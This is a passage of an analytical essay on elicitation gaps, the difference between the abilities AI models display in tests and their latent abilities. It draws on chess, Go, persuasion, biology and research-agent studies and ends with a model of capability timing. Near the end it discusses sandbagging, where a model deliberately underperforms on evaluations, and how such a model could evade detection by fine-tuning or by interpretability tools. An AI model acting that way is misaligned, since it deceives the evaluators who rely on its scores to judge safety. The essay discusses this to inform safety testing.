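Chess allows a closer look at imitation, because millions of people of known strength play online. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine models, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900, on a site where the average rating was 1525. Each model was most accurate for players at or near the level it had learned from, where it predicted 51% to 53% of moves.

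Much stronger chess programs were worse at predicting human moves. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's superhuman program AlphaZero, predicted at most 46% of them, and Stockfish, then the computer world champion, at most 41%. Maia's predictions became less accurate when it looked ahead through possible replies, although looking ahead makes chess programs play better. As with next-token prediction, being better than people at a task and being good at predicting people seem to be different abilities.

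Maia also used an adapted version of AlphaZero's network design. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000. Training on the same number of human games produced a model that chose the moves an ordinary player would choose. The design could support superhuman play, but training for a different purpose had not produced it. The study measured how well the models predicted moves rather than how well they played, so it doesn't show whether someone could get a Maia network to play far above its rating band.

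A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), uses one model for all skill levels and takes both players' ratings into account. It predicts human moves better than the original models at almost every combination of ratings, with the largest gains on errors and blunders. Set to imitate a beginner, *Maia-2* will tend to make a beginner's mistakes, although the same weights can also reproduce the moves of much better players. A tester who saw only the beginner setting would therefore badly underestimate the model. But changing the setting should bring out only the better human play it learned from, and nothing in its results suggests that it could play better than that.

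Some chess models outplay everyone they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to continue the written record of online games, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, yet both played at about 1500.

They did this only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less likely options. If p is the probability of a move, temperature τ changes it to p^(1/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 40% of players find the right move and the rest split evenly between two blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and plays the right move 40% of the time. At 0.1, it plays the right move about 90% of the time. Lowering the temperature in effect takes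 a vote among the players, and the right move wins because their mistakes are split between two moves.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every expert labels the same positions, a model that imitates the experts perfectly at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because its performance is the average of theirs. At a lower temperature, it can outperform them all if they make random mistakes or are good at different things. In the chess games, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few positions where one bad move would have done serious damage. The model's chance of choosing the move Stockfish rated best rose from about 23% to 30%.

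This is a true elicitation gap, because the weights stayed the same and changing one number took the weaker model about 500 points past its best teachers. But the result was a roughly average online player, and a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a 2000-rated player with extra mistakes. The 1500-rated player lacks knowledge that other 1500-rated players also lack, so a vote among them cannot supply it. They also say that their results give no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of human experts.

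### What search brought out in Go

The best support for the third premise comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from online games, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined this network with search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one.

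At each point in a trial sequence, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P/(1 + N).

Q is the average result of the trials that have used the move so far, P is the probability that the network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search first tries moves that a person would probably play. As N grows, P counts for less relative to Q, so the search can settle on a move that few people would have considered.

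The program judged the positions it reached by playing each game out quickly with a simpler network, also trained on human moves, and by using a value network that predicted the winner. The value network was trained on 30 million positions from games that a version of the first network, trained with reinforcement learning, played against itself.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later built AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The table gives the ratings of both programs with and without search.

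| Player | What it learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's first network alone | Human moves | 1,517 |
| The same network with search and quick playouts | Human moves | 2,416 |
| The full program on one machine, with the value network | Human moves and self-play | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | Self-play | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | Self-play | 5,185 |

Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, had a rating of 2,908. The two sets of ratings come from different tournaments, but the version of AlphaGo that beat him is rated about 3,140 in both, so they should be roughly comparable. A player with a lead of d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games, or 79% for a lead of 230 points.

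Search raised the first network's rating by about 900 points, a very large elicitation gap, using only the rules of the game and what the program had learned from human moves. This took the program from amateur strength to about 500 points below Fan Hui, who would have won about 94% of games against it. AlphaGo reached professional strength only with the value network, which came from new training. More computing helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from one search thread to 40 on a single machine raised the full program's rating from 2,203 to 2,890, and spreading the search across many machines with 280 graphics processors raised it only to 3,168.

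AlphaGo Zero's network by itself was about as strong as a professional Go player. With search and five seconds per move, the same weights were more than 2,000 Elo points stronger. If the Elo formula holds for so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. Another version of AlphaGo, rated lower than AlphaGo Zero with search, at 4,858, had already won all 60 of its online games against the world's best professionals. Someone who tested only the network without search would have missed that the system could play far above human level.

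In practice nobody could have made that mistake, because search was part of the training. Silver and colleagues had the program choose its moves by search and then trained the network to match those choices. The developers saw the superhuman play first, and the bare network was a deliberately weakened version. Search also depended on knowing exactly what position would follow any move and on judging the resulting positions quickly and well. Go allows both, but most work doesn't. A company considering a price cut, for example, can't know exactly how its competitors will react or quickly judge the situations that would result.

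AlphaGo Zero also shows that a system can become superhuman quickly even if it starts with no hidden ability. After 36 hours of training, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. When a system can practice this fast and be scored this reliably, it may stay at human level only very briefly.

### How far games resemble language models

Language models learn from far more data than these game-playing systems did. Each coin-collecting network learned from a single eight-minute run, while a language model is trained on the work of experts in almost every field. The people who produced that work make different mistakes and know different things, so the averaging effect that Zhang and colleagues found in chess should help language models on many more tasks. The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved several language models'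 answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. The robot in the earlier example gave a useful action zero probability, which a language model is less likely to do.

However, search and RL worked in games because the computer could always determine who had won. Some language model tasks can also be checked automatically, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. On these tasks, a model could perform much better once someone adds enough search, as AlphaGo's first network did. When people have to judge the result, search has less to guide it and probably improves performance less.

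AlphaGo's search worked better when guided by a network trained to imitate human moves than by an RL-trained one, even though the RL-trained network won more than 80% of the games between them. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. Some language models also solved more problems over many attempts before RL than after it, which suggests that a base model may likewise be a better starting point for search than the RL-trained version. Testers who look only at the finished model could miss what the base model can do with search.

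### Old language models with new methods

The most direct way to test the third premise would be to take language models that people once considered roughly human-level, keep their weights fixed, and apply methods developed after their release. If the premise is true, some of these models should turn out to be far superhuman.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to measure such gains. They reviewed five kinds of published methods: giving a model tools, prompting it better, building scaffolding around it, choosing among several of its answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain. For example, if a prompting method raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would take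 five times as much training compute, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

Most of the methods reviewed gave a gain of more than five, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. An old model could therefore perform like a considerably larger one at little cost, which matters when deciding whether a model is safe to release. But a gain of five or 20 only makes a model about as good as a larger model of the same period, and those models were not far superhuman either. The figures also come from different tests, and multiplying them together would wrongly assume that each method keeps its full gain when combined with the others.

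It is also unclear how much of this improvement came from eliciting abilities the models already had. Improving the prompt or choosing the best of several answers leaves the weights unchanged, so the gains come from the existing model, although the software that picks the answer may contribute too. Fine-tuning on new data can teach a model things it didn't know. A tool such as a web browser gives the model outside information, which lets it answer questions it could not answer alone.

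The more recent experiments on openly available models, described earlier, had similar results. Nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on their own labels must have come from elicitation, because no person supplied the answers. The closest thing to a hidden superhuman ability in these studies was the model's skill at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, but the people it beat were just a few recruited annotators.

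Three rounds of RL probably both brought out abilities that Databricks' search agents already had and gave them new ones, but the published results don't show how much of the improvement came from each. In the experiments on mathematics, by contrast, RL mostly made models reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

None of these studies found an old language model that was far superhuman. This is evidence against the strongest form of the premise, because researchers had good reason to publish such a result. But the evidence is limited because most of the models were small or medium-sized, since companies rarely release the weights of their best ones. Most of the tests also had answers that people already knew, so they could not have revealed a far superhuman ability.

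A better experiment would take a frontier model from two years ago and apply the best current methods without letting newer models teach it, since part of the improvement would otherwise come from the teacher. The researchers would then compare the old model with the best human specialists on tasks where a program can recognise a correct answer even if no specialist has found it. A developer that has kept its old weights could run this experiment fairly cheaply, and the result would be better evidence about the third premise than any number of experiments on small models.

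### Fine-tuning as an early detector

If an elicitation gap is likely, developers can try to find hidden abilities before ordinary use reveals them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. When given only a prompt with a few examples, models below a certain size do no better than chance on some tests, while larger ones start to succeed. They found that fine-tuning on the task moves this point towards smaller, less capable models.

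Fine-tuning can give warning of a capability before prompting reveals it. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has models trained with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of computing. On a test with four possible answers to each question, all five score about 25% when prompted, which is no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the models with 4 units or more beat chance. With 500 examples, only those with 8 units or more do. The developer fits a curve to show how the computing needed to beat chance rises as the number of examples falls, and extends it to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. If the curve gives 32 units at that point, the next model in the series, trained with 32 units, will probably be able to do the task with prompting alone.

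Snell and colleagues tested this on four standard benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and judging whether sentences are grammatical. In some cases, they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. That is a useful but small lead, and it may be less than one new generation of models.

The fine-tuned result matters to a safety tester even without the forecast. If a model can do something dangerous after training on a few hundred examples, then anyone who has the weights and the examples can make it do so now. Whether the training brought out the ability or taught it makes little difference to the danger, but it does matter for the third premise. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning, which could help to tell the two apart.

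Like other training on demonstrations, the method is of little use for far superhuman abilities, because no human can supply the examples. It works best for detecting abilities that people already have and a model is about to acquire. A few rounds of RL could extend it to tasks where a program can check the answer. Qu's experiment with Gemma shows how much sampling alone can miss.

### One model with two harnesses

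A gap can also come from the harness, the part of the scaffolding that connects a model to a test. If the test is a set of small interactive games, the harness passes each new screen to the model, sends the model's chosen action back to the game, and determines what record of earlier moves the model can see.

Suppose that people can solve every game in the set, and that a model solves 60% of them with a plain harness that treats every company's models alike, but 95% with a harness that adds its developer's own note-keeping tools. Better notes could help in a long game because a model that loses track of an early discovery may have to make it again.

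The 35-point difference would be an elicitation gap, since a tester who had only the plain harness would see a much weaker system. It wouldn't show that the model had improved over time, because both scores come from the same weights. The 60% would be the fairer figure for comparing the model with other companies' models, because those could be tested with the same harness.

The higher score wouldn't show far superhuman ability either, because people can solve all the games. The model might be able to do more, but its score would already be close to the test's maximum. The note-keeping tools would also account for part of the score. Users get the model and its tools together, though, so a developer that tested only with the plain harness would underestimate what it was about to release.

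## Can a model be far superhuman at something dangerous before it is human-level at research?

A model has a different latent capability, and a different elicitation gap, for each task. Chess programs that could beat any human were worse than Maia at predicting the moves of ordinary players, and language models may have equally uneven abilities. In the worrying argument so far, however, latent capability is a single quantity that passes human level at one moment.

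Suppose the online shop uses one model to repair its checkout program and to answer customers who want to return a purchase. The developer has trained the model on repairs for years and measures its success rate on them before every release. Nobody has trained the model to talk customers out of a refund or tested how well it can do so. The figures in the table are invented.

| Task | Best human | Model's displayed success | Model's latent success |
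|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the program | 90% | 65% | 70% |
| Talking a customer out of a refund | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The model looks worse than the best people at both selling and programming. Someone who found the right prompt could make it twice as persuasive as the best salesperson, but no prompt would make it a better programmer than the experts.

Real developers also divide their effort unevenly. They work hardest on coding and research because customers pay for those skills, software can score much of the work, and an AI that does research would speed up the developers' own progress. Other abilities, such as persuasion, may improve in pretraining without anyone aiming for them. The web is full of advertisements, sermons and political quarrels, often followed by people's replies, and a model can predict those replies better if it has learned what persuades people. Research is probably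 harder to learn this way, because published papers leave out most of the failed attempts and so give a model little practice at deciding when to abandon an idea.

The order in which abilities arrive matters because many people use research ability as the marker for when AI becomes dangerous. Some also hope for a period when AI can help with safety research but is not yet dangerous. That period may never come if a dangerous skill arrives first.

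### The dispute over persuasion

In 2024, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether a model could be far superhuman at persuasion before it was human-level at research. One side held that language models already understood the people who wrote a text unusually well, so the first models able to transform research might also have a latent ability to persuade far better than any person. The other side doubted that far superhuman persuasion would emerge from pretraining before human-level research ability, if developers made a realistic effort to elicit the research ability. A third position was that a model doesn't need to be better than people at persuasion in general, because one superhuman strategy that works in one dangerous setting may be enough. An evolutionary argument suggests that superhuman persuasion will come long after superhuman mathematics, because the ability to persuade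 others has affected people's reproductive success for a very long time, while mathematical ability mostly hasn't.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. The doubters' claim is only about persuasion that is *far* superhuman and that comes from pretraining. A model that narrowly beat the best human persuaders would not refute it, nor would one trained to persuade. Testing the claims therefore requires knowing whether a model beats the experts, by how much, and whether anyone trained it to do so.

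### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. To account for changes that would have happened anyway, the researchers compared these participants with a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

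The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was selected through a tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to persuade strangers. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

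| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

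Group averages could hide a few exceptional people, but when Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, none exceeded the AI's. The best person shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Because each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations, this method pulls individual estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

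The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### How much of the lead is speed

These results show that AI can beat experts at persuasion in text. It is far superhuman only if its lead comes from more than speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

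In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages about as long as the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points.

The researchers think the unrestricted AI won mainly because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the slower version. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up.

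The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five afterwards. The slower AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. Either the debaters were also doing something else well, or the AI's individual claims were less effective.

The tie also counts against the idea that AI persuades well because it understands people unusually well. If that were its main advantage, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote short messages slowly. But this evidence is limited, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, and a model can learn little about a stranger from six messages. A model with years of someone's emails might use a better understanding of that person in ways the experiment could not detect.

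The AI was superhuman at changing attitudes in these conversations, but not far superhuman. Its effect was about 40% larger than the best individual's, and its speed accounted for most or all of the lead. The donation result comes closer to far superhuman, because the AI raised about three times as much as professional canvassers did for a cause they knew well. However, the researchers didn't test a slower AI on donations, and the canvassers' effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

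For someone with bad intentions, it makes little difference whether the model's advantage comes from speed or skill, because a campaign or a fraudster would have no reason to slow it down. The two versions also show a small elicitation gap. A tester might think it fairest to limit the AI to a person's typing speed and message length, and would then conclude that it was about as persuasive as the best debaters. Removing those limits added about four points, with no further training.

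The experiments may also somewhat overstate how well the AI compares with human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to stop human persuaders from using AI-generated text, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A professional with a file of prepared answers might do better, as might someone the other person already trusts or a persuader who could speak instead of type.

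Most of the AI's effect on attitudes also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading matters less to a fraudster, who needs the victim to act only once, than to a political campaign that talks to voters months before an election.

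### Whether anyone trained the models to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues gave ordinary commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructions on how to persuade. They didn't train the models for the task, although earlier research had identified which instructions worked best. This fits the claim that models can become persuasive without anyone deliberately making them so.

The ability may not have come from pretraining. When developers train a chat model on human ratings, the raters may prefer answers they find convincing, which could make the model more persuasive even if the developers wanted only to make it more helpful. Training a model to answer factual questions well would also help it produce many relevant claims quickly.

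One could separate these causes by repeating the experiment with a base model and the chat model made from it. The base model would need a few example conversations to show it what to do. If it persuaded people almost as well as the chat model, most of the ability would have come from pretraining. If it did much worse, later training probably contributed more, although the examples might have failed to bring out what the base model could do.

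### Biology in a real laboratory

Persuading someone can be done with text alone, but many other dangerous tasks also require equipment and practical skill. For these tasks, a model can know more than experts without being much help to a beginner.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Frontier models had by then outperformed experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and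 OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. This is no evidence that AI helped, but the comparison is very imprecise because only nine people finished. The data are consistent with the AI group succeeding anywhere from a quarter as often to 2.6 times as often as the internet group.

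More people completed the individual steps, and these results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

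In their conversations with participants, the models usually gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials when a task required specific ones. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful.

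This experiment measured what beginners achieved with the models' help, so it didn't test whether the models themselves were far superhuman at biology. An experienced biologist might have asked better questions and caught the wrong sequences. The researchers also didn't examine whether the models' knowledge came from pretraining or from later training on science. The trial does show that the models of mid-2025 were not a large help to beginners in the laboratory, even though they scored above experts on written tests. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones could do.

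### Research that experts would accept

Research is the ability developers have tried hardest to elicit, so the doubters would expect it to appear early. It did so on tasks that a program can score. AI agents have beaten human experts at making a small language model train faster and at using weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention these results but point out that much research doesn't come with a score. A researcher also has to choose which ideas to test, decide what would count as an answer, and recognise when an approach has failed.

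To test this kind of work, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its running costs and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result from 1 to 6, as a conference reviewer would.

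The two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering except for one fault in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Poor judgment caused most of the trouble. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data and gave it up. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. The author who graded the agent's paper called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent.

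A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft and flagged many of the same faults. One objection was that six failed signals do not show that every signal will fail. But over 15 rounds of revision, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, RL could use its judgments as a score and quickly improve the research. But they can't be sure, because the reviewing model saw only bad papers and might reject good ones too.

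The models may therefore have more latent research ability than they showed. The researchers did try hard to bring it out. They tested several models before choosing one, gave the agents access to outside AI reviewers, and extended the deadline by a day. They didn't fine-tune the model or design software for these questions. When they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the software OpenAI built for it, they saw nearly all the same failures.

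Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. Their results show that the models they tested were below human level at open-ended research, but they didn't measure how much this holds back AI development. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, agents could speed it up a lot without the judgment they lacked here. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

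### Why hacking may run ahead of research

Hacking is more like the engineering that these agents did well than the judgment they lacked. Finding a fault in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. An attacker also usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, so a model can practise with automatic scoring and retry after failures.

A developer that trains a model to repair software may also make it better at breaking into software, whether or not it intends to. Hacking ability should rise along with coding scores, which developers watch closely, so they have more reason to expect it and test for it than an ability that grows unnoticed in pretraining. Very strong hacking ability would be weaker evidence that abilities grow this way than equally strong persuasion would be, because developers train coding so heavily.

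Speed complicates the comparison with experts here too. An agent that finds faults in an afternoon that would take specialists six months is only faster, not far superhuman. But the program's owner could still be in serious trouble, because an attacker who finds a fault that quickly can use it before anyone repairs it.

The doubters also treat research ability as a single skill. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models acquire research engineering skill well before research judgment. If so, a dangerous skill that depends mostly on engineering could appear before human-level research ability, even if the doubters are right about persuasion.

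### The order so far

AI models exceeded expert level at persuasion in short text conversations before they reached human level at open-ended research. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistently persuasive model in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but Claude Opus 4.8, a later model in the same series, failed at both research projects.

This order partly supports the side that expected persuasion first. The models didn't show far superhuman persuasion, except perhaps in the donation experiment, and their lead seems to have come from speed and volume rather than a deep understanding of the other person. The doubters' narrower claim, that far superhuman persuasion wouldn't emerge from pretraining, hasn't been refuted. But it is less reassuring than it seemed in 2024, because models overtook expert persuaders while they were still failing at research.

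The third position did best. In the experiments, the AI beat every group of experts by very quickly writing long messages full of factual claims, which is one strategy that works in one setting. The evolutionary argument may explain why the AI had no advantage without that strategy. People evolved to persuade each other a few sentences at a time, and at that pace the best debaters did as well as the AI.

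The order may also depend less on whether the task is persuasion or research than on how long it takes. A persuasive conversation took 14 minutes, while the work behind the two research papers took months. Agents already beat experts at some research tasks that a program can score, but none of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade a sceptical committee over six months. If length and ease of scoring determine the order, the first dangerous skills to appear should be those that an attacker can use in short attempts with quick feedback, whatever the field. One could test this by giving the same model short and long tasks in both persuasion and research. If it beat experts at the short tasks and lost to them at the long ones in both fields, a model's time horizon would predict what comes next better than its performance in any one field.

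## How the gap shifts the date at which dangerous capabilities appear

The fourth premise of the worrying argument is that someone or something can use a model's latent capability to cause harm. If that party can elicit much more from the model than the developer's testers did, the danger arrives earlier than if it can elicit only a little more.

### Who could use an ability that the testers missed

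A person who uses or steals a model today has roughly the same published methods as the developer's testers, so any difference in what they get out of it depends mostly on labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines a red team (a group hired to attack a system to test it) of 100 full-time contractors. This team would probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for and be more skilled. There may be no gap for such attackers, because the testers will already have got more out of the model than the attackers can.

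Many tests are much smaller. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested the model's abilities with five tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits its main tests of hacking ability to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. In simulated attacks on small company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that more would probably help. A criminal group that could pay for the computing might therefore get more from a model than AISI's main measure shows, without inventing new methods.

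People who use a model years after its release will have better elicitation methods than its testers had. Redwood Research points out that a developer can't assemble a red team to stand in for every machine-learning researcher in the world. A developer that keeps the weights on secure servers can repeat its tests as methods improve, and add protections if the results get worse. Once the weights are published, it can do little about worse results. Outsiders can also train new skills into the published model, so it may eventually exceed even the latent capability it had at release.

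Suppose, with invented figures, that a company publishes the weights of a model that can do tasks that take a professional 8 hours, and that the model would become dangerous at 64 hours. If outsiders' methods double that length every year, the model will become dangerous after three years, even if the company's testers drew out everything they could on the day of release. Newer models would probably have passed 64 hours long before then, but their developers could still restrict access to them, while nobody could withdraw the published model.

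If a model deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, the gap could be largest on the abilities testers care about most. Redwood Research thinks a sandbagging model would face a dilemma. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, those scores may look odd compared with its other scores or the trend from earlier models. Underperforming on many tasks makes ordinary training more likely to remove the behaviour. For example, a model that hid its general research ability would be working against all the engineers trying to make it better at research.

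This dilemma offers little protection when nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood Research gives the example of a model's ability to fool tools that read its internal state. Fine-tuning on demonstrations may not reveal deliberate underperformance either, because a model can often tell its own text from text written by others. It could copy the demonstrations during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

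The gap may be close to zero for a lone attacker today, but it may grow for years once a company publishes the weights. For the model itself, the gap may be large on one task and absent on others.

### A simple model of the timing

The illustrative model below uses a single measure of ability, the time horizon: the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Real abilities are more uneven than a single measure can capture, as the comparison of persuasion with research showed.

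Suppose the displayed horizon doubles every T months, and the latent horizon is always G times as long. The displayed horizon must then double log₂(G) times to reach the level that the latent horizon has today. Latent ability therefore reaches any threshold

T · log₂(G) months

before the tests show it. If T is 4 months, a gap of G = 2 gives a lead of 4 months, and a gap of 8 gives 12 months.

The shift in date grows with the logarithm of the gap, so large gaps matter less than one might expect. At T = 4, a model that could do tasks eight times as long as its tests suggest would be only a year ahead of its results. Smaller gaps shift the date by weeks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 when METR moved its tests to new software. That ratio of about 1.5 amounts to a shift of a little over two months. However, the ranges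 of uncertainty overlap heavily, and the difference was very small on a larger set of tasks.

The same reasoning gives the length of the period in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous. People can use only the ability they manage to elicit, so suppose AI becomes useful when its displayed horizon reaches U. If someone or something can use all of its latent ability, it becomes dangerous when its latent horizon reaches D. At that moment the displayed horizon is D/G. The time the displayed horizon takes to grow from U to D/G is

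T · log₂(D / (U · G)) months.

For example, suppose T is again 4 months, and AI becomes useful at 8 hours and dangerous at 128 hours, so D/U = 16.

| Gap (G) | Displayed horizon when danger begins | Useful but not dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 hours | 16 months |
| 4 | 32 hours | 8 months |
| 16 | 8 hours | 0 months |
| 64 | 2 hours | −8 months |

A negative number means danger comes first. The worrying argument therefore holds only if G is greater than D/U, which is 16 here. People who agree about the gap can still disagree about the timing if they disagree about D/U. For example, someone who thinks useful work takes nearly as much ability as a dangerous attack will find even a gap of 2 alarming.

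For a weaker attacker, one can replace G with the ratio of what that attacker could elicit to what the testers elicited. The model can't represent abilities that no human has, because a time horizon is defined by how long people take to do a task.

### How fast horizons are growing

The lead depends on T as much as on G, and estimates of T vary with the period and the tasks. All rows of the table except the last show METR's January 2026 estimates for tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that models complete half the time. The last row shows AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The last two columns show the results of the formula.

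| Trend | Doubling time | Lead if G = 2 | Lead if G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 6 months | 19 months |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 4 months | 13 months |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 3 months | 9 months |
| AISI, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5 months | 14 months |

METR later corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so the exact values have changed somewhat. AISI's estimate was still eight months in November 2025. Two models tested after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. Four months is a reasonable round figure for T, but it could easily be wrong by a month or two.

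The measurements are least reliable at long time horizons, where the dangerous levels may be. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Its best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. If horizons double every four months, going from the low end of that range to the high end takes more than eight months, about the same as the lead that a fourfold gap would produce.

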